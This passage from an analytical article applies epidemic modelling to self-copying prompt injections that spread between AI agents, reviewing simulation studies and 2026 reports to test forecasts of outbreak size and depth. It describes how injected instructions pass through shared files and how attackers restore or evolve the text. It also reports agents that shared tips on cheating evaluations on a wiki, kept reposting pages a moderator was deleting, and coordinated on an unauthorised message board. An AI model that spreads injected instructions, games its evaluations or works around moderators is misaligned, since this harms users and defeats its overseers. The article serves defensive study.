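Assistants infected near the end of a run also distort the estimate of the dispersion parameter k. They have little time to infect anyone, so counting them as cases that infected nobody makes the spread look more uneven than it is. *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* found that excluding cases at the ends of transmission chains raised estimates of k for human diseases about tenfold. If the true k here were 7.9, the chance of dying out would be 38%,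 close to the Poisson result. Excluding every assistant that infected nobody would make the spread look too even, because some of them had plenty of time to infect others. Among assistants infected in the first 30 steps of runs that lasted more than 50 steps, 43% infected nobody.

The value of R also comes from conditions that favour the attacker. The researchers built the simulated networks so that outbreaks would neither die out nor infect everyone trivially, and an outside service restored the injected text in each new file. In a separate test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash without the service, infected assistants left the instruction out of 32% of the files they wrote at the first hop and about 65% at the second and third. Without the service, R would therefore fall along the chain, and a calculation that uses the same value for every generation would underestimate the chance that the outbreak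 dies out.

### Reporting the result

In *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021) ask forecasters to define what they are predicting, state the model's assumptions, justify how far ahead they predict, explain the uncertainty and summarise the result in plain language. They also distinguish a forecast, which predicts what will happen, from a projection, which works out what would happen under given conditions. *AgentWorm*'s 95% is a projection, because nobody has measured how many peers OpenClaw agents have or how often operators clean them.

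Whether a forecast outbreak counts as severe can depend on the definition used. Thompson and colleagues consider three ways to define a severe epidemic: too many infected at once, too many infections in total, or an outbreak that lasts too long. In the Kimi-K2.5 projection with half of the infected agents cleaned per cycle, an outbreak settles at about 14,800 infected agents. An operator that can tolerate 20,000 infected agents at once would almost certainly stay within its limit. An operator that can perform only 20,000 clean-ups in total would reach its limit within three cycles at that level.

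For the file-sharing example, a report that follows these guidelines might read:

An instruction that starts in one infected assistant will probably die out without causing an outbreak (64% chance, range 52% to 84%). If an outbreak does start, it will eventually reach about 67% of assistants (range 34% to 82%). The higher chance of dying out goes with the smaller outbreak. These figures assume a large population that mixes evenly, assistants that stay immune once cleaned, and an attacker whose service restores the text at every hop. The ranges cover only sampling error in R. If three unconnected assistants are infected at the start, the chance of no outbreak falls to 26%.

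## Checking forecasts against observed spread

A forecast is properly tested only when it predicts an outbreak that was not used to estimate its inputs. The previous section's forecast for file-sharing assistants has not been tested this way, because R and the dispersion parameter came from the same 12 simulated runs that a check would use. Comparing the forecast with those runs can still reveal errors in the formulas, since neither number determines how many assistants an outbreak reaches or the shape of its curve. Two simulations from 2024 allow only a narrower check, because the researchers chose the contact pattern that the formulas assume.

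### Random pairs in 2024

In the *Agent Smith* study, Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that paired up at random in each round and passed a malicious image from memory to memory. Under their round-by-round equation, the number of carriers grows by almost half per round at first if every exposure succeeds and no agent loses the image. With one initial carrier among a million agents, 2.5% of agents carry the image after 25 rounds, 57% after 34 and 99% after 41. This is close to a logistic curve, which rises exponentially and then flattens as clean agents run out.

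Most of that shape follows from the set-up. Because agents are paired at random, carriers meet clean agents in proportion to the clean agents' share of the population. The agents also all receive the same image, so a single chance of infection can be used for every pair. A simulator with these properties produces a nearly logistic curve whatever language model the agents run on. The model only determines the chance of infection and the chance of losing the image. A good fit would confirm that both stayed roughly constant during the outbreak, as expected when agents forward an image file unchanged. It would provide no evidence about agents that choose their contacts or rewrite what they pass on.

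The simulated town in *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) allows the same comparison with text. If each of the ten agents talks to one random partner per turn, and every conversation between an infected agent and a clean one infects the clean one, then two agents are infected after the first turn. In the second turn, those two talk to each other with probability 1/9 and infect no one new; otherwise, they infect two more agents. Averaged over all possible pairings, it takes 4.66 turns to infect all ten. Lee and Tiwari observed 4.7. Random pairing alone therefore accounts for the speed, provided that nearly every conversation between an infected agent and a clean one infected the clean one.

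The same calculation for 50 agents gives about eight turns, but the spread in the larger town took more than nine. Something besides the pairing slowed the spread, perhaps conversations that failed to pass on the text. The pairing also cannot explain why the instruction died out in the version without the raised importance rating.

### Thirty-six small workflows

*Share-Borne AI Virus* replaced random pairing with a simulation in which people's work determined which files their assistants read. Each simulated person had a personal assistant with a private memory. Assistants could not message each other, and they read, wrote and edited files only when their own users asked. To spread, an instruction therefore had to get from a file into an assistant's memory, from there into a new file, and from that file into another assistant.

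The 36 workflows had 3 to 12 assistants and lasted 10 to 20 time steps. They covered six settings, including customer support, healthcare operations and social gatherings. At the start of each run, one assistant held one file with the injected instruction, and all other files and memories were clean. The researchers ran every workflow twice with each of four models. A language model then judged which memories and files carried the attacker's goal, and a manual audit of its labels found no errors.

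The first two columns of figures give the average share of assistants infected. The others give the share of runs in which the goal reached a given hop, counting infection from the original file as hop 1.

| Model | Goal in memory | Fully infected | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 80% | 57% | 40% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 78% | 67% | 61% | 44% |
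| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 99% | 92% | 88% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 100% | 93% | 93% | 76% |

The simplest forecast of depth assumes that a chain has the same chance of continuing at every hop. With the continuation rates from the measurement section, 29% of GPT-5.6 Luna runs and 46% of Kimi-K2.6 runs should reach hop 4, close to the 24% and 44% in the table. The same formula gives 80% for GPT-OSS-120B and 94% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, well above the observed shares, but many of their chains were still active when the workflow ended. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that 73% of GPT-OSS-120B chains and 85% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro chains would survive to hop 7. A constant rate gives 64% and 89%. This is a fairly good fit, although some agreement was expected because the rates come from the same runs.

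A chain could fail because no clean assistant read an infected file, or because one read it but did not adopt the goal. Clean assistants that read an infected file adopted the goal 69% of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna, 76% with Kimi-K2.6, 94% with GPT-OSS-120B and 100% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At most 55% of clean assistants' reads were of an infected file, so exposure limited the spread more than adoption did.

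Assistants in the busiest workflows received an average of 4.6 files from others, compared with 1.2 in the lightest ones, so a count of contacts would predict the most spread in the busiest workflows. With Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, those workflows had the least spread. Only 12% and 14% of reads by clean assistants, respectively, hit an infected file, and about 55% of those hits infected the reader. Over 4.6 reads, these rates imply that 27% and 31% of assistants would become infected. The observed shares were 22% and 26%, so the two probabilities account for the spread quite well. But a forecaster would not have known in advance how often assistants would encounter infected files, and that rate was lower in the workflows with the most contacts. Those workflows were also the largest and longest, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having more contacts.

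The content of the instruction also affected how far it spread. Most of the goals were harmless preferences or false beliefs. When the researchers used only goals that would weaken security, steal data or falsify records, the share of runs reaching hop 4 fell from 24% to 8% with GPT-5.6 Luna and from 76% to 39% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of assistants with the goal in memory fell less, from 38% to 27% and from 98% to 91%. *Share-Borne AI Virus* describes every measure as equal or lower for these goals, but its figures show full infection rising from 73% to 80% with GPT-OSS-120B and from 71% to 89% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each workflow ran only once with the harmful goals, but a forecaster who measures transmission with a harmless test phrase would probably overestimate how many hops a harmful instruction travels.

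All these results depend on the attacker's text-restoring service. The researchers tested a version of the attack without the service on a fifth model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in 30 of the workflows. It fully infected 21% of assistants and reached the second hop in 30% of runs and the third in 12%. Because the model also differed, the gap between these figures and those in the table can't be attributed to the service alone. This version did better where people routinely pass on structured briefings, reaching the second hop in half of the healthcare operations runs but a tenth of the personal productivity runs.

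### Reach in populations of thirty

An epidemic can't spread far in workflows of at most 12 assistants, so the researchers built three larger populations of 30 people, each with about 190 tasks spread over 60 time steps. Three assistants in each population started with an infected file. The researchers ran each model once on each population, and the R and dispersion values in the previous section come from these 12 runs.

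Memories that carried the goal retained it at a rate of about 100% for as long as the researchers checked, up to 15 time steps. The recovery rate was therefore close to zero, so SIR describes these populations poorly, because its final-size equation assumes that each infected assistant eventually stops spreading. With 10% of the population infected at the start, the equation becomes r = 1 − 0.9e^(−Rr). The table compares its predictions with the reach in each model's three runs.

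| Model | Early R | Predicted reach | Observed reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 58% | 60–80% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 70% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 71% | 90–100% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 85% | 77–97% |

The prediction was too low for three of the four models, and by at least 19 percentage points for two of them. Besides the missing recovery, the R values are probably too low. R should describe a population in which nearly all assistants are still uninfected, but *Share-Borne AI Virus* calculates it from assistants infected by step 15 and counts all the infections they went on to cause. By step 20, 28% of the assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna were already infected, as were 36% to 43% of those running the other models. If a third of the readers that early GPT-OSS-120B cases could have infected already had the goal, R in an uninfected population would have been about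 2.4 instead of 1.57. The predicted reach would then be 89%, just below the observed range.

R later fell below 1 for every model. Assistants infected between steps 16 and 30 infected an average of 0.94 others with GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.68 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 0.57 with GPT-OSS-120B and 0.41 with Kimi-K2.6. This fall has to happen in a closed population because each infection has only one source. If three of 30 assistants start the outbreak and the other 27 all catch it within the group, the average is 27/30, or 0.9 infections per assistant. The 103 early cases caused about 171 infections, which left roughly 115 for the other 215 infected assistants, or about 0.5 each. Late cases also had less time to infect others before the run ended. The fall in R therefore doesn't show that assistants became more careful.

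The previous section's forecast gave a 26% chance of no outbreak when three unconnected assistants start out infected. At that rate, about three of the 12 runs should have had no outbreak, and the chance of an outbreak in all 12 was only 3%. All 12 had one, but the researchers had arranged the tasks to prevent the infection from dying out. Between 65% and 80% of assistants were within three hops of a starting one, and at least two independent files could reach every assistant. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the 26% would hold in a population that nobody had arranged.

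One run does reveal a forecast error unrelated to this arrangement. A DeepSeek-V4-Pro assistant read its infected file and did not adopt the goal. In a branching process, the chain would have ended there, but three other assistants later read the same file and became infected. Those three and the assistants infected downstream of them made up 25 of the run's 28 infections. When infection spreads by file, the chain ends when people stop opening the file, which can be long after its first reader has resisted it.

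Infections were very uneven, as the dispersion values suggest for every model except GPT-5.6 Luna. Over the 12 runs, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, and the most prolific fifth caused 69% of transmissions. In 10 of the 12 runs, more than half of all infected assistants traced back to one of the three starting files. It was not clear early on which file would dominate. In one GPT-OSS-120B run, the lead changed three times, and one file's line of infections paused for 23 steps before infecting five more assistants.

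Forty-two of the 360 assistants never became infected. Of these, 25 never read a file the judge had marked as infected, although eight of them read files the judge had not examined. The other 17 read at least one infected file without adopting the goal, and 15 of those ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. One Luna assistant read six infected versions. If each read had independently failed to infect it at the 31% rate from the small workflows, the probability of six failures in a row would be about 1 in 1,100. This is only one case, but it is consistent with *AgentWorm*, where agents that refused once tended to refuse again.

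These estimates rest on few cases, since only 19 to 30 assistants per model became infected by step 15. The researchers also had to infer who infected whom. For each infected assistant, they treated the source as the last file it had read before its infection that came from an infected assistant or from the start of the run. The judge had examined that file in 24 cases and found it infected in 23. The inference therefore seems sound, but the check covers under a tenth of the infections.

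### Why the growth was a straight line

Infections in the larger populations grew at a roughly steady pace of one assistant every two time steps, or every two to three with GPT-5.6 Luna. The standard models instead predict exponential growth at the start. With an R of 1.66 and ten steps between an assistant's infection and the infections it causes, three infected assistants would become 8 after 10 steps, 16 after 20 and all 30 after 30. Steady growth from three would give 8, 13 and 18 at the same points. The two forecasts match at 10 steps and differ by only three assistants at 20, so an observer could not have told them apart early in the outbreak. They differ on when the outbreak ends, and the runs took 51 to 55 steps.

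The size of the population partly explains this. A logistic curve is nearly straight in the middle, and an outbreak that starts with 10% of the population infected skips most of the early exponential part.

The task schedule explains more of the straight-line growth. The researchers fixed in advance who would read and write which files at each step, and allowed at most eight tasks per step. Nearly every assistant that became infected did so during its first task or shortly after. The correlation between the step of an assistant's first task and the step of its infection was 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match. Infections therefore rose at about the rate at which assistants received their first tasks. *Share-Borne AI Virus* attributes the straight line to how often people exchanged files, which is consistent with the schedule's effect, but the researchers chose that frequency. In an office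 where assistants work all day and files reach many readers at once, growth could well be exponential.

Chain depth depended less on the schedule. Chains reached seven or eight hops with GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as the small workflows had suggested. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the constant continuation rate gives a run a 7% chance of reaching hop 8, but one of the three Luna runs did. A larger population with three starting files has many chains running at once, and a run's depth is the depth of its longest chain. A continuation rate estimated from small groups will therefore tend to underestimate the deepest chain in a large one.

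### Why network measures did not predict reach

In epidemic theory, spread depends heavily on the contact network, so the researchers looked for this effect in the 36 small workflows. They calculated nine measures of each workflow, including size, average number of sharing partners, number of readers per file and the extent to which an assistant's partners also shared with each other. They compared how the workflows ranked on each measure with how they ranked by share of assistants infected. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means they are reversed, and 0 means they are unrelated. With results from the four models pooled, all nine correlations fell between −0.05 and 0.07.

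This is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because the workflows hardly differed in the respects that matter most for a threshold. Every sharing network was a connected random network with about half of all possible links, and none had pronounced hubs or isolated groups. In each one, the infected file could reach every assistant if every step succeeded.

Pooling the models hid further differences. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the instruction infected almost every assistant in every workflow, which left almost no variation for any measure to explain. With GPT-OSS-120B, it spread further in workflows that were larger, longer and better connected, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.46. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it spread less where assistants had more partners and files had more readers, with correlations of −0.41 and −0.33. These opposite trends cancel out when the models are pooled. The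 researchers made many comparisons and prudently decline to interpret the trends, so it remains unclear whether the network had no effect or effects that differed by model.

The measures also describe where files could go instead of where infected files went. Two workflows with identical networks can have very different outcomes if, in one of them, the first infected assistant leaves the instruction out of the only file that others read. With Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the infected share ranged from zero to 100% within one level of workload. The nine measures did not include the spectral radius of the next-generation matrix, which is the measure the theory itself uses.

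In the populations of 30, an assistant's number of readers mattered only after it was infected. Assistants with many readers became infected earlier in 11 of the 12 runs, but mainly because the schedule gave them earlier and more frequent tasks. Among assistants with at least five tasks, 93% of those with many readers and 92% of those with few eventually became infected. Once infected, the widely read assistants caused most of the spread. The three that infected the most others, with 19, 16 and 12 direct infections, were each the most widely read assistant in their run, so screening the files of widely read assistants first is an obvious defence to consider.

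### Six copies of Grok 4.3

Niu and colleagues tested their theory by adding links between six copies of Grok 4.3. With two, four and five links per agent, the first agent misled an average of 0.667, 1.333 and 1.667 others, which was always a third of those that saw the false answer. This constant third could be an average over tasks, with some questions harder than others, in which case every agent would be at risk. But if some agents were more gullible than others, most of the network might never have been at risk.

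The second explanation is correct. The six agents had private sources with stated reliabilities of 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.86 and 0.90. A false answer from another agent always came with a rating of 0.80. Since Grok always followed the ratings, the agents with 0.74 and 0.78 adopted the false answer every time, and the three with ratings above 0.80 kept the correct one. The agent with 0.80 had a tie, so its answer was uncertain. The 36 questions rotated the ratings and the starting position through every combination, so each agent was vulnerable in some questions, but the content of the question never affected the outcome.

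With two vulnerable agents among six, and every starting position used equally often, a neighbour of the first agent is vulnerable exactly a third of the time. The average number of vulnerable neighbours is therefore 0.667 when the first agent has two neighbours, 1.333 when it has four and 1.667 when it has five. Anyone who knew the ratings and assumed Grok would follow the rule could have calculated these figures before the experiment.

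The final reach can be calculated in the same way. In the 12 questions that the researchers followed to the end, the average fraction of the other five agents that adopted the false answer was 0.200 on the ring and 0.333 both with four links per agent and on the complete network. These values match an arrangement in which the two vulnerable agents sit side by side. On the ring, a false answer that starts next to the pair infects the nearer agent, then the other. If it starts with one of the pair, it infects the other. If it starts on the far side of the ring, it reaches only agents that reject it and stops. Each case covers two of the six starting positions, so the average is one agent in five. With four or five links per agent, the answer reaches every vulnerable agent wherever it starts, which gives an average of 1.667 out of five, or 0.333. The fifth link raised the number misled at the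 first step but did not change the final total.

This also explains why an R of 1.67 on the complete network overestimated the reach so badly. That value assumes each agent had a one in three chance of adopting the answer, whereas four of the six had no chance and two were certain to adopt it. The matrix of Niu and colleagues allows each agent its own probability. With those probabilities, only the two vulnerable agents can infect each other, and R is 1 on all three networks. Even that value relies on the two infecting each other back and forth, which could not happen because each agent decided only once. The theory therefore holds up when it uses each agent's own probability instead of the average adoption rate. The experiment is a good check on the arithmetic of links, but it is a poor guide to how readily agents believe false claims because the researchers set that through the ratings.

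### Reports from deployed systems

To calculate R from a real outbreak, an investigator needs to know which agents were infected and which agent's content infected each one. Contact rates and transmission probabilities would also work if both were measured in the same system. Reports from 2026 describe four cases that come up in discussions of AI worms, but none of the reports provides either set of data.

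OpenAI's report on self-copying injections, published on 25 September 2026, comes closest to the subject. The company came across them in June while using its attack model to train GPT-5.6 to resist injections, according to the Chinese trade report *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026). The attack model searched for text that would make an agent repeat the injection where others could read it. As Cross points out, OpenAI's examples show one agent copying the text, but no second agent then reads it. One example involves several steps in the messaging program Slack, but these steps lead a single agent from message to message, so they are not hops in an outbreak. A search of this kind can show that such text exists, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary agent would copy it.

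*GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest model resisted over 97% of attacks on several benchmarks of indirect injection in browsing and developer tools. If the remaining 3% all led the agent to copy the instruction, an infected agent would need to contact more than 33 others for R to reach 1. That is a lot for an assistant that writes a few emails a day, but not for one that posts to a busy channel. This estimate is rough because the benchmarks contain fixed sets of attacks and OpenAI had trained the model against similar ones.

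*Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count from a live system, the social network Moltbook. A January 2026 risk assessment by Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam found 506 posts there with injected instructions for AI readers within 72 hours, or about seven an hour. The count shows that agents on the site could encounter such instructions, and a forecaster could use it to estimate how often an outbreak has a chance to start. But it measures posts rather than infections, so it doesn't show whether the instructions spread between agents. Some of the posts could be copies published by agents that had read earlier ones, or a few people could have written all 506 with scripts.

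Anthropic's report on AI worms, which news outlets covered in October 2026, concerns a different kind of spread. *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) explains that these worms are programs that use AI to break into devices and copy themselves there. In one case, a program divided itself among 15 Android TV boxes and drew a little computing power from each. The 15 boxes were hosts that one program used together, so 15 is not an R. Even a measured R for such a worm would not carry over to injected instructions, because the worm's spread would depend on security flaws and on how fast owners patch their devices, whereas an injected instruction needs only an agent that reads and follows it.

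The wiki case is the best documented example of agents passing content to one another outside a laboratory, though it was not an attack. Fortune (2026) reports that agents OpenAI was testing used a German wiki as a message board to exchange tips on cheating at their evaluation tasks. Reuters, which broke the story on 4 September 2026, reported that two researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by agents on the site, according to 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026). SiliconANGLE dates the first successful edit to 24 May and the end of the editing to 22 June, an average of more than 500 edits a day.

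The wiki worked much like the shared files in the simulations, although nobody had planted an instruction there. Pages remained available after the sessions that wrote them had ended. When a moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents put up backup copies. 极客公园 reports that one agent noticed the deletions were going in alphabetical order and left a note directing others to a page whose name began with several Zs. An epidemic model with a constant clean-up rate for files would not have captured this response, because the clean-up prompted new copies.

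Estimating R for the wiki would require knowing which agents read a page and then did something they would not have done otherwise. Edit counts don't show this, since one agent can make hundreds of edits. Counting each new writer as an infection would not work either, because agents with the same model and similar tasks run into the same obstacles, and several could have thought of using the wiki independently. To distinguish the wiki's influence from independent discovery, an investigator would have to match the site's page views with OpenAI's session logs and check whether agents that had opened a page were more likely to write one than agents that had not.

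## Ways the forecast fails and how each shows

Agents that run on the same model can produce the same idea without getting it from each other, as may have happened on the German wiki. They are also likely to react the same way to the same injected text. The formulas for R leave this out because they treat each contact as an independent draw.

### Agents that fall together

Suppose every infected agent contacts five others, and each contact infects with probability 0.4, so R is 2. If the contacts are independent, the extinction probability q satisfies q = (0.6 + 0.4q)⁵, which gives q ≈ 0.11. An outbreak therefore follows about 89% of the time, and in a large, well-mixed population it reaches about 80% of the agents.

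Now suppose that all the agents share one model and one set of standing instructions, so that a given text works on all of them or on none. If 40% of texts work, an outbreak follows 40% of the time and infects nearly every agent. Averaged over texts, R is still 2. Ten introductions would make an outbreak almost certain if the agents were independent, but here the chance stays at 40% when all ten carry the same text.

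Real populations probably lie in between. If half of all texts infect 70% of readers and the other half infect 10%, the average is again 40%. But R is 3.5 for the first kind and 0.5 for the second, so the chance of an outbreak is about 50%. A forecast that assumes independence overestimates how often outbreaks start and underestimates how far the worst ones spread.

A forecaster can detect whether agents tend to be infected or spared together by testing several texts on many agents each. If each of 20 agents had an independent 0.4 probability of infection, about 96% of texts would infect between 4 and 12 agents. Counts near 0 and 20 suggest that the infections are not independent. The forecaster should then make a separate forecast for each text and average the results, instead of averaging the probabilities first.

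Agents with the same leanings can also appear to infect one another when they don't. Liu (2026), in *Contagion Networks*, had three agents running on the same DeepSeek model judge one another's answers, and measured how far each agent's choice of reasoning strategy shifted. The spectral radius of the resulting matrix was 1.50 when no agent was told to prefer a strategy and 1.30 when the agents had different preferences. Liu concludes that the model's built-in leanings drove the contagion, but three copies of one model could drift the same way without influencing each other. These values also aren't reproduction numbers, because Liu sets each agent's influence on itself to 1, which guarantees a result above 1. Without that term, the values are 0.50 and 0.30.

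Wu and colleagues raise the same doubt about a real incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board during an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face. An outside investigation counted roughly 1,200 participants, but some may have found the board on their own. The best check is a control group of agents with the same model and tasks but no contact with the others.

### Content that needs several sources

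An instruction that can infect an agent through one contact is what sociologists call a simple contagion, and each further message from the same sender is another chance of infection. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, describe complex contagions, which people adopt only after contact with two or more sources. With a complex contagion, one message each from two senders may infect an agent, but a hundred messages from one sender will not. If agents waited for several peers to confirm a claim, as Habiba and Khan propose for gossip, they would turn it into a complex contagion.

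Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, had each node adopt once a given fraction of its neighbours had done so. With a threshold of one fifth, an agent with five links adopts after one neighbour does, but an agent with ten links needs two. Watts called nodes that need only one adopting neighbour "vulnerable", as *Local cascades induced global contagion* explains. A cascade from a single agent has to start among these. If p_d is the share of agents with d links and v_d is the share of those that are vulnerable, it can grow when

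Σ d(d − 1)·p_d·v_d / ⟨d⟩ > 1.

If v_d equals T for every d, this is Newman's percolation threshold. But under a fractional threshold, v_d falls as d rises. For a threshold of one fifth and randomly placed links, the left side is 1.94 when agents have three links on average and 0.91 when they have six. Adding links can therefore stop a cascade that starts from one agent, whereas it helps a simple contagion with a fixed probability per link to spread. *Threshold Cascade Dynamics in Coevolving Networks* describes the resulting window, outside which agents have too few or too many links for a cascade. In this example, the window runs from about 1 to 5.8 links per agent on average.

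Centola and Macy found that long ties, which join distant parts of a network, can hinder a complex contagion. A disease can reach a new group through one long tie, but a complex contagion needs a wide bridge, with enough links for someone on the far side to hear from several adopters. It would therefore never cross the single link between the two teams of 50 in the conductance example.

A test with one infected sender would give a transmission probability near zero for such content, and so an R near zero. That forecast would be right if the content enters through one agent, but it could badly underestimate the spread if the content enters through many agents at once. A test in which several infected agents press one clean agent overestimates the spread from a single entry point.

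Language models show this kind of response to claims. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, told a small Qwen model a prediction of the next day's temperature in Boston and how many of its ten peers had accepted it. As that number grew, the probability that the model would adopt the prediction followed an S-shaped curve, low at first and then rising steeply. For a plausible temperature, it passed 50% at three peers if they were experts and at 9.4 if they were unreliable. Agents with a credulous persona needed only one peer, and highly sceptical ones never adopted the claim. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) found the same shape when agents changed their opinions.

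Banerjee and Moghaddas then placed 30 such agents on networks with the same average number of links. Claims near the tipping point ended up convincing 67% of agents on clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours tend to know each other, and 43% on nearly random ones. An R based on the number of links would be about the same for both networks, and one that allowed for wasted contacts inside clusters would be lower for the clustered networks, even though the claims spread further there. But clustering helps a claim spread only when a single source hardly ever convinces an agent. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) concludes that long ties speed up even threshold contagions if some adoption happens below the threshold.

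The experiment also showed that an outbreak can persist after the conditions that started it are gone. Banerjee and Moghaddas added permanent believers until the whole group accepted a claim. When they removed the permanent believers, the group still believed it. An operator who assumed an SIS model would expect the belief to fade once conditions returned to those under which it had not spread.

*Believed but Not Said* found that a single attacker infected discussion groups more slowly than several did, and that the infection ended at a lower level in every model. This fits social reinforcement, but several attackers also send more messages, which could explain the difference. To separate the two explanations, a forecaster can compare five messages from one sender with one message from each of five senders. If each message independently has a 10% chance of infecting a reader, both arrangements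 infect 41% of readers. If five senders infect many more than one sender does, the forecasting model needs the number of sources as an input. Most of the self-copying instructions in earlier sections infected agents from a single source, so leaving out the number of sources probably matters more for forecasts of false claims and shared norms than for forecasts of those attacks.

### A response that depends on the number of contacts

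Even a curve for several sources can mislead if the forecaster measures it on agents with the wrong number of contacts. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) simulates 1,000 agents running a small Mistral model. Each agent saw one of four political posts, learned how many of the accounts it followed had shared it, and decided whether to share it too. An agent that declined reconsidered whenever more of its contacts shared the post.

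The researchers measured the response separately, with 200 queries for each combination of m sharing contacts out of d. If 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, an agent shared it at most 1% of the time. If 20 of 100 had, the rate was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. Agents therefore followed neither a fixed fraction nor a fixed number. With f(m, d) as the chance of sharing at one decision, an agent that ends up with m sharing contacts has shared the post with probability

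F(m, d) = 1 − (1 − f(1, d))·(1 − f(2, d))·…·(1 − f(m, d)).

Baumann and Starnini put F into equations for cascades on networks. The equations closely predicted the results of the full simulations, including the share of initial sharers needed for a large cascade. This success is less surprising given that the agents had no memory and knew only the post and the two numbers, so the measurement covered everything that could affect their decisions.

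The predictions failed when they used a response averaged over agents with different numbers of contacts. For three posts, averaging made the forecast cascades start too easily on every network. For the fourth, which supported gun ownership, the error reversed on a sparse network where agents had two contacts on average. Agents with three contacts, one of whom had shared this post, shared it 82% of the time, but the averaged response was 45%. The forecast therefore missed a large cascade and underestimated the final proportion of agents who shared the post by up to 50 percentage points.

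The error is zero when all agents have the same number of contacts and grows as the numbers become more unequal. Good predictions for evenly connected teams and poor ones for networks with hubs suggest this error. Baumann and Starnini tried to find a correction factor, but errors differed about twofold between posts with similar dependence on the number of contacts. The only repair is to measure the response at the numbers of contacts that occur in the network. This took them about two million queries per post, for agents with up to 155 contacts.

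### Instructions that change on the way

Forecasting with R also assumes that the tenth infected agent is as infectious as the first. In *AgentWorm*, copied text decayed along the chain, and a weaker kind of influence can decay without disappearing. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) told the first of six agents to love a three-digit number. That number happened to make the model they used more likely to name a particular animal as its favourite. Each agent passed a message about the number to the next. The researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal, so any effect on later agents had to come from text that seemed unrelated to the animal.

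For lions, the numbers raised the first agent's rate of naming the animal to an average of 427 times its usual level, and the sixth agent's to 3.1 times. Random numbers also raised the rate, so part of the increase came from talking about numbers at all. Compared with random numbers, the increase was twentyfold at the first agent and about twofold at the sixth. Of the ten animals, six still showed a statistically significant difference at the fourth agent and three at the sixth. Weckbecker and colleagues also used numbers that made the model more or less truthful. The gap in accuracy on a quiz about common misconceptions fell from 1.0 percentage point at the first of three agents to 0.4 at the third.

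A forecast that classes each agent as either infected or clean does not fit a bias that weakens gradually. A low threshold for infection will overstate the harm at later hops, and a high one will miss a bias that is still spreading. Searching the messages for the animal's name would find no transmission at all. The forecaster has to test how agents behave at each hop and let the strength of the effect vary. Weckbecker and colleagues add that the link between number and animal is specific to each language model, so a chain of different models could pass on the number without the bias.

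Suppose R is 2 for the original text but falls by 30% with each hop, to 1.4, 0.98, 0.69 and so on. The expected number of new infections is 2 in the first generation, 2.8 in the second and 2.7 in the third, and it keeps falling after that. The average outbreak infects about 12 agents, including the first, before it ends. If R were assumed to stay at 2, the forecast would be a large outbreak most of the time.

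The decay also depends on whether later agents can read the injected text themselves. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), three agents judged the same official evidence in turn, and injected comments shifted the first agent's judgement by 0.171, the second's by 0.105 and the third's by 0.078. When all three could read the comments, the shift at the later agents was 0.032 larger on average. A forecaster who measures decay along a chain of messages will therefore underestimate spread in a system where every agent can open the original file, so the model should count each reading of that file as a new first hop.

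Copies can also become better at spreading, as some did in *Mind Viruses*. Suppose the original has an R of 0.8, and one transmission in a hundred produces a version with an R of 1.5. A single introduction has about a 2% chance of leading to a large outbreak, but over 100 introductions the chance is nearly 90%. A forecast based only on the original text would put both chances at zero. To detect this, an operator can collect late copies and test them on clean agents. If they infect more readers than the original does, the forecast needs a separate row and column for them in the next-generation matrix.

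### Attackers and defenders who adapt

Attackers and defenders can both change the parameters during an outbreak. An attacker who sees the spread slowing can rewrite the text, so a forecast based on the first version will be too low. In the logs, the transmission probability would rise over time at every hop, rather than only along particular chains of copies. Rewriting doesn't always work, though. *Mind Viruses* reports evolving its text again to defeat agents that had received a warning, but the warning still protected them.

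In many cases, those warned agents also persuaded the infected agent to rewrite its own identity file, which cured it. The standard models leave this out. Recovery then depends on whom an infected agent meets, as it does for spreaders in the Maki–Thompson model. Suppose infected agents recover at 0.1 per hour on their own, meet two others an hour and have a 10% chance of being cured by each warned agent they meet. If half of the population has the warning, recovery doubles to 0.2 per hour. The warning also halves the number of agents at risk, so R falls to a quarter of its original value, while a forecast based only on the number of protected agents would put it at half.

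A defence can also create the shared fate described at the start of this section. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) examines defences against malicious images like the one in *Agent Smith*. These defences place a common "cure" in agents' memories. Cured agents keep retrieving it, which suppresses the infection but makes the agents permanently more alike. An attack that gets past the cure could then work on all of them, and a forecaster might miss this risk because R has fallen.

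Whether adaptation matters depends on how fast the outbreak spreads. In *Believed but Not Said*, five of six models reached half their final infection level within one round of discussion, and about 80% of infections had happened by the fourth round. Constant parameters may be good enough for an outbreak that ends before anyone can react. For slower outbreaks, the operator has to re-estimate R regularly and avoid projecting far beyond the latest estimate.

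### Small groups

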